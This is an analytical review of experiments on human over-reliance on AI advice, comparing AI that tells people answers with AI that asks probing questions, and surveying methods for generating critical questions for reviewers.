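If people think harder when they must answer for themselves, they should also learn more. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used this idea to measure thinking indirectly. Participants compared pairs of meals and said which contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Each nutrition fact was relevant to three questions: one before any help, one with help and one afterwards. When people improved, their score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

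improvement = (later accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. Gajos and Mamykina ran a separate experiment for each kind of help. For comparison, every participant also answered some questions without AI and learned only whether each answer was right.

| Kind of AI help | Improvement while helped | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI |
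|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's immediate answers, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than no AI. A repeat of the experiment with new participants confirmed this. An explanation such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat" left people to work out which meal it favoured, much as a probing question leaves the reviewer to draw a conclusion.

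The middle row counts against the idea that producing an answer is enough. These participants answered first and still learned nothing extra, perhaps because they then only accepted or rejected the recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that deciding first may reduce over-reliance by making people stick to what they already know, without making them examine the AI's information. That would be weak protection for a reviewer who knows little about the subject.

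The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments do not show whether people would recognize a misleading explanation. With only two meals to choose from, the explanations also hinted strongly at the answer, more than most probing questions would.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested whether leaving gaps in an explanation makes people think. Its 474 participants either looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. All saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the effort of filling the gaps protected people, partial explanations should have reduced it most. The result fits better with the idea that explanations help by making a suggestion easier to check.

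Some research outside AI advice supports general prompts to think. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (Jessica, 2022), a post on a statistics blog, mentions research in which people seemed to spread less misinformation after being asked to consider whether a headline was accurate. But people scrolling through social media may not be thinking about accuracy, so the prompt gives them a goal. Reviewers already have that goal, so asking "Are you sure?" may add little.

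### Considering the opposite

The evidence that specific alternatives help is older and comes from experiments without AI. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases have a common source: people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe. They tested this by having people evaluate new evidence about a social issue on which they already had a view, and choose how to test an impression of someone's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias in both tasks more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is close to a comparison between a specific question and a general prompt.

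Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the method to anchoring in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). They proposed that an anchor makes people recall information consistent with it. For example, a high suggested price for a used car would bring its good features to mind, which would raise people's estimates of its value. Asking why the price is wrong should then bring the bad features to mind as well. In their first study, car experts who listed arguments against a suggested price moved less towards it than experts who did not.

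Their second study found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive. The counter-question seems to push people's judgments away from the anchor without removing the anchor's effect. Such questions are therefore useful to a reviewer who has already seen a verdict, but they call for caution because a question like "What would make this verdict wrong?" pushes reviewers away from right verdicts as well as wrong ones. Neither paper tested people on a mixture of right and wrong advice, so it is unknown how much these questions harm reviewers' judgments when the advice is right.

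It also matters who thinks of the alternative. The car experts found their own arguments against the price, using knowledge they already had. An assistant that asks "Could another bridge have been longer?" has chosen the alternative for the reviewer, and if it chooses badly, the reviewer considers the wrong one.

### Making the check cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed that people rely on an AI when checking it takes more effort than seems worthwhile. This view differs from explanations based on anchoring or lazy thinking, which make over-reliance sound like a defect of the human mind. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

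A simple version of this account is that a reviewer checks a verdict if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the verdict is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal this, L the loss from accepting a wrong verdict and C the cost of checking. Suppose a reviewer thinks that 10% of verdicts are wrong, a check would expose 80% of those, and each mistake costs the reviewer the equivalent of 50 cents. A check is then worth 4 cents. If it takes 6 cents' worth of effort, the reviewer accepts the verdict, but a question that halves the effort makes checking worthwhile.

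Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong, so participants could check the suggestion by following the path.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes, which were hard to solve alone, people with the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Directions in words ("left, up, right") contained the same information but were tedious to follow, and they did not help. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct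 answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The verdict was on the screen throughout, so its absence can't explain any of these results.

On this view, forcing steps also work by reducing the time or effort a person saves by accepting a suggestion without checking it. A 30-second wait removes much of the time saved. A good probing question would instead make the suggestion easier to check, and users might resent that less.

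The maze explanations had an unusual advantage, because every wrong one contained a visible mistake. Language models can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer without any obvious error. A review by Microsoft (2024) of about 50 papers on generative AI found that explanations designed for verification helped reduce over-reliance, as did expressions of uncertainty and the AI's critiques of its own answers.

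*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations and sources. In the study, 308 people received difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

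| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with right and wrong answers alike. Sources helped them tell the two apart, but most people still accepted the wrong answers even when they had sources and no explanation. The effort of checking probably explains part of this, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

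Three of the 12 wrong explanations visibly contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. But there were only three contradictory explanations, and their questions may have been easier for other reasons. An assistant could in principle ask a probing question about such a contradiction ("What share of 430 million is 213 million?") without saying that the answer is wrong.

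More people look at evidence when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims. Two evidence documents for each claim were one click away on the same page, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Explanations from the AI reduced the share who opened all the evidence from 83% to between 55% and 57%, depending on whether the explanation defended the verdict or described the AI's uncertainty.

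Even so, the explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdict. Overall, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. These figures are not comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, because participants who had doubts could choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer.

In an early trial for the same study, Warren and colleagues asked three people to say whether each claim was true or false. The participants often became so absorbed in the evidence that they ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, and the researchers then changed the task to draw attention back to the AI. Three people are too few to show much, but in an assistant for reviewers, evidence that distracts from the verdict might be an advantage.

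### Which explanations fit the evidence

The results favour two of the four explanations. Hiding a verdict, at least at first, protects people when the verdict is wrong, as the meal experiment shows most clearly. Making checks easier also helps, even when people can see a verdict. The case for making people produce an answer is weaker, since participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation learned nothing extra and full explanations beat partial ones. Considering the opposite has good support from experiments on human judgment, but none of the AI experiments above tested it separately.

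Neither those experiments nor Google DeepMind's included a probing question, and Danry and colleagues' test of reworded explanations cannot by itself distinguish between all four accounts. Most of the benefit of questions may therefore come from the missing verdict, and an organisation could get it by hiding the verdict until the reviewer has examined the work. The best reason to expect more from a question is that it can direct the reviewer's attention to a specific part of the work. This is also its main risk, because an assistant that has misunderstood the work will direct the reviewer to the wrong part.

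## Do people judge claims and decisions better when the AI asks instead of tells?

Very few experiments have compared an AI that asks with an AI that tells, and their results conflict. In a 2023 experiment, people spotted more flawed arguments when an AI asked about the reasoning than when it explained the flaw. In a 2026 experiment, people checking facts improved their accuracy more when the AI gave a direct answer than when it asked questions. The results may conflict because the tasks made different demands. People can work out for themselves whether a conclusion follows from the sentence before it, but a question about a fact doesn't help them much if they don't know the fact and can't look it up.

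### Judging arguments

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, had 204 people judge whether statements about socially divisive subjects were logically valid. A statement is valid if its conclusion follows from the reason it gives, whether or not either is true. In one condition, participants had no help. In another, an AI explained why the statement was or wasn't valid (a "causal explanation"). In the third, the AI turned the information behind its assessment into a question.

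One of the statements was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain had repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces the screen where participants saw the AI's question about this statement. The table shows how each kind of help would look for the same statement. Its question closely paraphrases the one on that screen, and its explanation is an invented equivalent.

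| Condition | What the participant sees with the statement |
|---|---|
| No feedback | Nothing |
| Explanation | "This is invalid, because the fate of one bill tells us nothing about other things a government could do." |
| Question | "If one British bill failed to bring equality of opportunity, does that rule out every other government action?" |

Participants recognised logically flawed statements significantly more often when the AI asked questions than when it gave explanations or when they had no help. The explaining AI also gave recommendations, according to the MIT Media Lab project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. The experiment therefore compared asking questions with giving something close to a verdict with reasons, which makes it the most direct evidence in favour of asking.

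However, the explaining AI was always correct, so participants could have judged every statement correctly by agreeing with it. Since they caught fewer flaws with explanations than with questions, they must have ignored or rejected some correct explanations. The questions reduced this under-reliance, but the experiment could not test independence because the explaining AI never gave wrong advice for participants to resist.

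The divisive subjects may partly explain why people resisted correct explanations. Someone who distrusts government programmes might take "invalid" to mean that their opinion is false and dismiss the AI as biased. The question is easier to accept because it takes the bill's failure as given and is only about what follows from it. If this is why the questions worked, they would help less with an uncontroversial sentence about a bridge, where the reviewer has no opinion to defend.

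Danry and colleagues found that questions did better than verdicts when the assistant was right, at least for flawed arguments. The break-even formula for verdicts and questions assumed the opposite. If questions also did less harm when the assistant was wrong, an organisation would always do better with questions. But a form of help that persuades people more when it is right may also persuade them more when it is wrong. In an invented example, reviewers miss 30% of the flaws that the assistant caught if it explains them and 20% if it asks about them. Of the flaws that the assistant misread, they miss 50% with explanations and 70% with questions. Questions are then the better choice only if the assistant misreads fewer than a third of the flaws. This reverses the usual advice, because questions now suit the more accurate assistant.

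Such harm is plausible because the questions depended on the AI's classification of each statement. For example, suppose an argument says that nobody under 18 can vote in this election and Anna is 17, so Anna cannot vote. An AI that misclassified this as a hasty generalisation might ask, "Does one rule about age really settle whether Anna can vote?" A reader who takes the question as a hint may start to doubt a sound argument. Alongside its example, Microsoft warns more generally that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them with the system's actual users.

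The question about the Equality Bill is also leading, so participants could easily guess what the AI thought of the statement. A more neutral question, such as "What would have to be true for this conclusion to follow?", would reveal less of the AI's opinion, but nobody knows whether it would help as much.

Danry and colleagues report a gain only for flawed statements, but whether people became better at judging arguments also depends on how they treated valid ones. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives second-hand figures for one flawed statement, which claimed that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. Half of the participants accepted this reasoning as it stood. When the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays will be aggressive, 70% spotted the error.

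Suppose that result held for all the flawed statements, and that people without help wrongly rejected 20% of the valid ones. Their sensitivity, d′, would be z(0.5) − z(0.2), or 0.84. If questions raised wrongful rejections to 37.5%, sensitivity would still be 0.84, and people would have caught more flaws only because they had become more suspicious of every statement. Questions would improve discernment only if wrongful rejections stayed well below 37.5%.

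The other reported effect is a slight sign of such a general suspicion. MIT Media Lab says the questions increased people's need for information before they made up their minds. It is usually good when a reviewer wants to check more sources, but a reviewer doesn't need a source to see that one bill proves little about all government action. Wanting to check also only weakly predicts checking. When Kim and colleagues put links beside an AI's answers, more than half of the participants never opened one.

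The Equality Bill statement also has a false premise. Parliament passed the bill as the Equality Act 2010, and the Act was still in force when the experiment came out in 2023. This did not affect participants' scores, because they only had to judge the logic, but a reviewer of AI-written text would have to catch both the factual error and the logical one. The question "If one British bill failed..." assumes the false premise, so someone could answer it correctly, reject the argument, and still believe that Britain had repealed the law.

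No direct replication appears to have come out by December 2026. A replication would need to include wrong classifications as well as right ones, and to report results separately for valid and invalid statements.

### Checking facts

The most similar later study found a less favourable result. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge 40 claims as true or false and compared eight styles of advice. The baseline was an "Oracle" that stated the relevant fact directly. Socratic questioning asked about missing evidence, and "scaffold explanation" walked people through the deduction step by step. Another style offered competing interpretations, one shifted attention to a side issue, and one left out key information. The last two were deliberately unreliable, with one giving misleading advice and the other including absurdities meant to arouse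 distrust.

Participants first gave an answer and said how sure they were. They could then submit it or ask for advice and revise it. They asked for advice in 77% of cases. The direct answer and the step-by-step explanation improved accuracy more than Socratic questioning and the other styles. The explanation also encouraged deeper reflection, even without asking a question.

One of the claims placed the television series *How I Met Your Mother* in Los Angeles. An Oracle would say that it takes place in New York, and anyone who read that could correct a wrong answer. A Socratic question might be "Which scenes tell you what city the characters live in?" It would help a viewer who had half forgotten the series, but not someone who had never watched it. For the Equality Bill statement, the reason and the conclusion were both on the screen, so the question only had to get the reader to connect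 them.

This would explain why questions did well in one experiment and less well in the other, although the second has a serious weakness. Each style of advice came with its own five claims, and no claim appeared with more than one style. Sabouri and colleagues chose claims that people had found about equally difficult in an earlier dataset, but equally difficult claims can still differ in how much advice helps. Suppose the gain from advice varies between claims with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average gains for two sets of five claims would then typically differ by about

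15 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 9.5 percentage points

even if the styles worked equally well. Recruiting more participants would not solve this, because they would all see the same pairings. The researchers themselves call the study an exploratory probe.

Participants chose whether to ask for advice, which further complicates the comparison because the statistical models covered only the cases in which they asked. Each style of advice had its own animal picture, so participants could recognise a style they found unhelpful and stop using it. Those who kept requesting questions may have differed from those who kept requesting direct answers.

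The direct answers were also always right, because the researchers wrote them from the dataset's reference evidence. As with the arguments, the telling AI had no chance to mislead anyone. The experiment also included deliberately unreliable styles, and these improved accuracy modestly too. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that noticing bad advice makes people scrutinise the claim as well. A simpler explanation is that participants may have worked out which animal to distrust, because they learned after every claim whether they had been right. In a true-or-false task, reliably wrong advice is as informative as correct advice, because people can reverse it. At work, an assistant is wrong occasionally and without warning, and reviewers may learn the truth weeks later or never.

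As in the meal experiment, participants' preferences did not match their accuracy. They most liked the style that shifted attention to a side issue. They most disliked competing interpretations, largely because these took time.

In a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested how people's own skill changes after an AI has told them the answers. For a month, 67 people judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real news or AI-generated fakes. After each first judgment, an AI based on OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and argued for the right answer over as many as nine exchanges, reinforcing the participant's judgment if it was already right. Participants then judged new items alone.

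Accuracy rose by 21% on average when people had the AI's help. But by week four, their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, with the decline mainly in recognising fakes. If being told the answer has this effect on reviewers, it would weaken their judgment even when they work without the assistant, and an organisation that relies on them to catch the assistant's mistakes would slowly lose that protection.

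The decline may have other causes. All the participants talked to the persuading AI, so the study doesn't show whether people who worked alone for a month would have declined too. Participants might have become bored, or the later items might have been harder. They judged only four new items without help in each session, so individual scores are very rough. The study also didn't test an AI that asks questions, so it is only indirect evidence on whether questions would have helped people keep their skills.

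Before the study, Rani and colleagues tested their AI on 55 items and removed the six it misclassified. This makes sense for a tool intended to correct false beliefs, but only those six items could have shown whether people would follow the AI when it was wrong. An 11% error rate is high enough to matter for an assistant that argues its case over nine rounds.

### Decisions without a right answer

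In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) tested a questioning AI on a decision with no answer that a researcher can mark as correct. The decision was how a community should respond to climate change when the options differ in cost, fairness and effectiveness. The study compared three equal groups of secondary-school students, 270 in total. The first group investigated the problem with an AI that asked Socratic questions, pressed for evidence and refused to make the decision. The second did the same investigation with printed questions that matched the AI's as closely as possible. The third learned the same content through ordinary teaching.

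Before and after the lessons, each student completed worksheets on seven steps of decision-making, such as analysing data, comparing options and planning how to monitor the results. Raters scored every step from 1 to 4, for a total between 7 and 28.

| Group | Score before | Score after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that asked questions | 12.3 | 18.3 | 5.99 |
| Printed questions | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.63 |
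| Ordinary teaching | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.59 |

Students with the AI gained 3.40 points more than those with ordinary teaching. The investigation with printed questions accounts for 2.04 of those points, or 60%, and the AI for the remaining 1.36. The difference between the AI and the printed questions is 0.69 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider moderate to large.

So an AI that adapts its questions to a student's answers seems to help more than a fixed, printed checklist. But its advantage was largest for monitoring (0.52 standard deviations) and for planning how to carry out a decision (0.44), and smallest for comparing options (0.13) and for identifying the problem and analysing data (0.15 each). A reviewer's work mostly resembles the last three steps, where the checklist did nearly as well as the AI.

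The AI also did more than ask questions. It raised counter-arguments and the interests of people the student had overlooked, which is closer to a critique. One of the clearer advantages for its users was in considering those interests, but the AI may simply have given them the ideas. Its users were also briefed on how to check an AI's claims, which may have made them more careful in general.

The statistics probably overstate how certain the result is. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the three groups, and students in the same class share a teacher and influence one another. The usual correction is to divide the effective number of students by

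design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

where n is the number of students in a class and ρ the share of the variation that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and a ρ of 0.1, both assumed here, the design effect is 3.4. The reported t statistic for the AI against the printed questions, 4.61, would then fall to about 2.5. With only seven or eight classes in the comparison, that is on the edge of significance.

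It is also odd that no student's rating on any step fell between the first worksheet and the second. The study had 270 students, each rated on seven steps, which makes 1,890 pairs of ratings. Even when students improve, some normally have a bad day or meet a stricter rater, so a study this size should contain at least a few declines.

Students who checked the AI's claims against the supplied sources more often also gained more, with a correlation of 0.52. Gousopoulos sees this as a sign that questioning makes students active instead of dependent. But diligent students may check more and learn more whatever an AI does. None of the 90 students met the study's threshold for over-reliance, but the main question had no right answer, so it is hard to tell when following the AI was a mistake. The experiment also didn't include an AI that gave answers, so it cannot show that questions produced less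 reliance than answers would have.

### Questions for people who already know the job

Students can gain from questions that an expert would find obvious. When Fischer and colleagues showed their back-pain prototype to six spine specialists, they generally felt that its questions would do little to help them reflect. The specialists said they already considered factors such as earlier operations and thought others, such as the patient's age, were less important.

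The team wrote the prototype's five questions in advance, and the prototype filled in details from the patient's record and the software's predictions. For a patient of 47, it asked whether age was relevant and pointed out that 50 is a warning threshold. It asked when and where on the spine a previous operation took place, and added that earlier surgery reduces the effect of another operation by 15% to 25%. The other three questions concerned the clinician's confidence, whether the prediction had changed their initial judgment, and whether the patient's expectation of recovery could be improved.

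The question about earlier surgery shows how asking could protect independent judgment. The software takes previous operations into account but not their dates, so an operation from 20 years ago can strongly affect the prediction even though a clinician might reasonably disregard it. By asking for the date, the prototype draws attention to this omission and gives the clinician a reason to depart from the prediction. The specialists probably didn't need the reminder, but they thought such questions could help novices understand the software and avoid simply relying on it.

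They also saw some value in the questions as reminders for themselves when they were less focused, for instance at the end of the day. Such reminders could be worth having even if an expert finds nearly all of them redundant. Suppose a clinician forgets to ask about an earlier operation in 1 of 50 consultations, and a question prevents half of those lapses. The question would then be useful once in 100 consultations. In an interview, the clinician would truthfully say that asking about earlier operations was already part of their routine, and they might start to ignore the question long before the hundredth patient.

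Some of the questions contained a good deal of advice. The one about confidence included the software's own confidence in its prediction, 42.58%, which could easily anchor the clinician's answer. Another included the claim that changing a patient's expectation of recovery from "no" to "yes" would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32%. The software can calculate only how its prediction changes when someone edits that field. Patients who expect to recover may do better because they are less ill to begin with, in which case encouraging a pessimistic patient would not double the chance of success. Clinicians may overlook this possibility if they concentrate on whether the expectation can be changed.

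Fischer and colleagues drew five conditions for an effective question from the interviews. It should fit the context, concern something outside the clinician's standard reasoning, be possible to answer and act on, come at the right time and not demand too much. The requirement that a question be answerable fits the contrast between arguments and facts, where questions worked well if people could answer them from what was in front of them. Asking about something outside standard reasoning is harder, because what is standard depends on the person. A question about the date of an operation is obvious to a surgeon but may be new to a trainee.

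The clinicians gave opinions about a prototype, and the team did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. Every question appeared beside the software's predictions, so the clinicians never experienced questions as a replacement for advice. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which questions experts would tolerate than of whether asking works better than telling.

An AI can also leave a decision open without asking questions. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Miller, who argues that an AI should help people evaluate options by giving evidence for and against each one instead of recommending one. For a patient with back pain, such a system would list the evidence for and against both surgery and physiotherapy. The clinician would have no recommendation to accept but would have help finding the evidence, which avoids the main weakness of questions about facts.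 The system would still select what to list. If it overlooked how long ago an earlier operation took place, the case against surgery would look stronger than it was, and the omission might be harder to notice in a neat list of pros and cons than in a recommendation.

An AI can also act as devil's advocate and argue against whichever option the person or the software prefers. This resembles the instruction to consider the opposite, except that the AI supplies the arguments. It gives people more material to consider than a bare question does, but a fluent argument against a correct decision could talk them out of it. A chatbot that Reicherts and colleagues built in 2022 relies more on questions. According to Fischer and colleagues, it probes people's thinking with context-dependent questions.

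### The studies compared

| Study | Task | Comparison | Was the AI ever wrong? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danry and colleagues | Judge whether arguments on divisive subjects are valid | Question, explanation or no help | No | People recognised more flawed arguments with questions than with explanations or no help |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Judge factual claims | Eight styles of advice, including questions and direct answers | Only in styles designed to be unreliable | Direct answers and step-by-step explanations raised accuracy most |
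| Rani and colleagues | Tell real news from AI-generated fakes | Accuracy before, during and after talks with a persuading AI; no questioning AI | No; the researchers removed the items it misjudged | Accuracy rose with help, but unaided accuracy fell over a month |
| Gousopoulos | Plan a community's response to climate change | Questioning AI, printed questions or ordinary teaching | Not measured; the main decision had no right answer | Reasoning improved most with the AI, with little advantage over printed questions in analysing data and comparing options |
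| Fischer and colleagues | Choose a treatment for chronic back pain | None; interviews about questions shown beside predictions | Not tested | Six specialists found the questions mostly routine but useful as reminders |

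## Which questions are worth asking, and how can a system generate them?

A question is worth asking if it points the reviewer to something that may be wrong and that the reviewer would not otherwise have checked. Researchers have built several kinds of system that write such questions. They have mostly rated the questions rather than measured whether people who read them caught more errors, so the results are only indirect evidence about reviewing.

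Four methods differ mainly in what the system starts from. The table gives an invented example of each for the sentence about the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

| Method | The system starts from | Possible question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature contributions | A prediction and the inputs that pushed it up or down | "What supports the word 'longest'?" |
| Critical questions | An argument and its type | "Did the website that calls it the longest compare it with other arches?" |
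| Splitting a claim | A sentence that makes several claims at once | "Which other steel arches had opened by March 1932?" |
| Cross-examination | An answer and the explanation that came with it | "The explanation covers arches built before 1930. Does that rule out one built in 1931?" |

### From a prediction to a question

In *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) list ten elements of a decision that a question can address. They combined a classroom guide to Socratic questioning with a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems. Designers normally use that bank to choose an explanation that answers the user's question. The team reversed this and used the explanation to ask the user a question.

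The table applies the ten elements to a doctor whose software recommends back surgery. Most of the example questions are invented.

| Element | Example question |
|---|---|
| Case information | "How recent is the pain score?" |
| Relevance of data | "Does smoking matter in this case?" |
| Dataset | "Did the software learn from enough patients like this one?" |
| Causal structure of the recommendation | "Do these symptoms really point to surgery?" |
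| Alternatives | "What else could relieve the pain?" |
| The decision-maker's assumptions | "What did you expect before you saw the recommendation?" |
| Stakeholder preferences | "Would the patient accept a long hospital stay?" |
| Consequences | "What will you do if the operation fails?" |
| Change intervention | "Could the patient stop smoking first?" |
| Model behaviour | "At what age would the recommendation change?" |

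An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher saw no obvious gaps in the list, but the team did not test which elements improve decisions. Some elements, such as people's preferences, have no use in fact-checking because they don't affect facts such as which bridge was longer.

Fischer and colleagues have since proposed a way to generate such questions automatically. The input is a patient's record and the software's prediction. A technique called LIME then estimates how much each item in the record contributed to the prediction. As *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes it, LIME makes many altered copies of a case, gives more weight to those closest to the original, and fits a simple formula to the predictions for all of them:

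prediction ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an item in the record, such as age or an earlier operation, and its weight w shows how much that item raised or lowered the prediction. For text, LIME usually deletes words and records how the prediction changes.

A language model then receives the prediction and the items that count for and against it, with an instruction based on the taxonomy. One instruction is to write a question about why the doctor would choose the treatment despite the reasons against it. The resulting question might be why the doctor prefers conservative care when the patient has had surgery before and doesn't expect to recover.

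A few of the generated questions mentioned variables missing from the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. The team suggests giving the model medical reference material to reduce such errors. A program could also reject any question that mentions something outside the record, but this would block questions about important information that the record lacks. In their 2025 paper, Fischer and colleagues had advised against using language models for this job because the questions could be irrelevant or unreliable.

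*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that LIME can give different explanations for the same input on different runs. Two doctors with the same patient might therefore get questions about different risks. LIME's explanations also describe the software rather than the patient. If the software ignores smoking, LIME will give smoking a weight near zero and the question will probably leave it out, although the doctor may need to consider it.

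### Questions that fit the argument

The philosopher Douglas Walton and others catalogued common types of argument, called argumentation schemes, with critical questions that test each one. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, give the example of someone who says sunscreen is unnecessary today because a Dr Smith says nobody needs it in May. This is an argument from expert opinion, so a listener should ask whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care, whether other experts agree and what exactly Dr Smith said. If the speaker instead argues from analogy, such as "I was fine without sunscreen yesterday", the listener should ask whether today's weather is similar.

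A system that uses this method identifies an argument's type and fills in the matching questions. A language model can also write critical questions without the catalogue. To test how well models do this, Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 passages from political debates, a radio programme and online discussions, with about 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled a question "useful" if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage, "unhelpful" if it was valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if, for example, it was unrelated or could apply to any text. They labelled about 61% useful.

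The researchers then had 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 write three questions for each of 34 test passages. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 57% useful questions. The scores are probably too low, because the automatic scoring compared each new question with those already labelled and counted it as not useful if none matched. Some models' questions were also formulaic. Half the questions from two of the models asked how the speaker addressed some matter or what evidence supported some claim.

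*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams generated critical questions about the same 34 passages. People checked the questions that the automatic scoring could not match. The winner scored 67.6%, with 69 useful questions out of 102, and the runner-up had 64. The better of the organisers' two simple baselines scored 52.9%. In one passage, Hillary Clinton discussed a trade agreement without naming it, and many systems made up which agreement she meant. When a debate moderator accused Donald Trump of lying, many systems wrote questions that pressed Trump instead of testing the moderator's claim.

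*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which used one model to write eight candidate questions and another to pick three. In a separate test with small open models, random picks were useful 55.9% of the time, the model's picks 59.3%, and picks by an "oracle" that knew the labels 93.5%. The model therefore achieved only about 9% of the possible improvement over random picking.

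Part of that gap comes from the scoring. About a quarter of the random picks matched no labelled question, and the oracle could avoid such questions while the model could not. But choosing does seem hard. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had language models label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid without examples to compare them with, the models' agreement with people was close to chance.

Putting the catalogue's argument types in every prompt made the questions more alike, so Favero and colleagues got the best results by generating half of the candidates with the types in the prompt and half without. A "useful" question also need not reveal a mistake. Asking whether Dr Smith is an expert could challenge the sunscreen argument, but Dr Smith may be a leading dermatologist.

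### Splitting a claim into parts

Many false sentences are mostly true, so a system can split a sentence into parts, as the Google DeepMind assistant did, and ask about each one. For the bridge sentence, the output might be:

- When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?
- Is it a steel arch bridge?
- How long is its main span?
- Which other steel arches had opened by then, and how long were they?

A reviewer could confirm the first three points and still accept the false sentence. Only the last question reveals the mistake, because "longest" compares the bridge with every other bridge. A system that splits a sentence mechanically may produce questions only about the bridge named in the sentence. It may also separate words that depend on each other. For example, dropping the date changes the answer to "Was it the longest steel arch?"

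Extracting the parts is unreliable. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, tried a conventional program and several language models on a related task, turning sentences into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Both approaches sometimes missed critical information and produced imprecise statements. This is only indirect evidence of how often a tool that splits claims for human reviewers would fail.

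More parts also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a reviewer wrongly doubts 5% of true parts, and the errors are unrelated, they will wrongly doubt at least one part of a true five-part sentence about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

### Cross-examining an explanation

Villa and colleagues extracted those statements to test whether a language model would contradict its own explanation. Their system takes a multiple-choice question, the model's answer and its explanation. It looks for statements that connect the explanation to the original question, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and works out how the model should answer if it is consistent. It then runs the model on these questions and flags any answer that differs from the expected one.

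In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donated items for an auction and another handed out flyers. Asked who was giving, the model chose the guest with the flyers, although its explanation described the other guest as "giving items". The system then produced the question "Is donating items giving?", which the model would have to answer "no" to be consistent with its choice.

The team's best version produced a top-rated question, one that could reveal a contradiction and came with the right expected answer, 45% of the time. It failed to produce a complete question and expected answer 30% of the time. When a language model wrote the questions without the extraction step, only 7% of attempts failed, but 38% earned the top rating and 45% produced a proper yes-or-no question that couldn't reveal a contradiction. Developers may prefer the version with more failures, because a program can filter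 out an incomplete output more easily than a pointless question. These results come from just 20 explanations by a single model.

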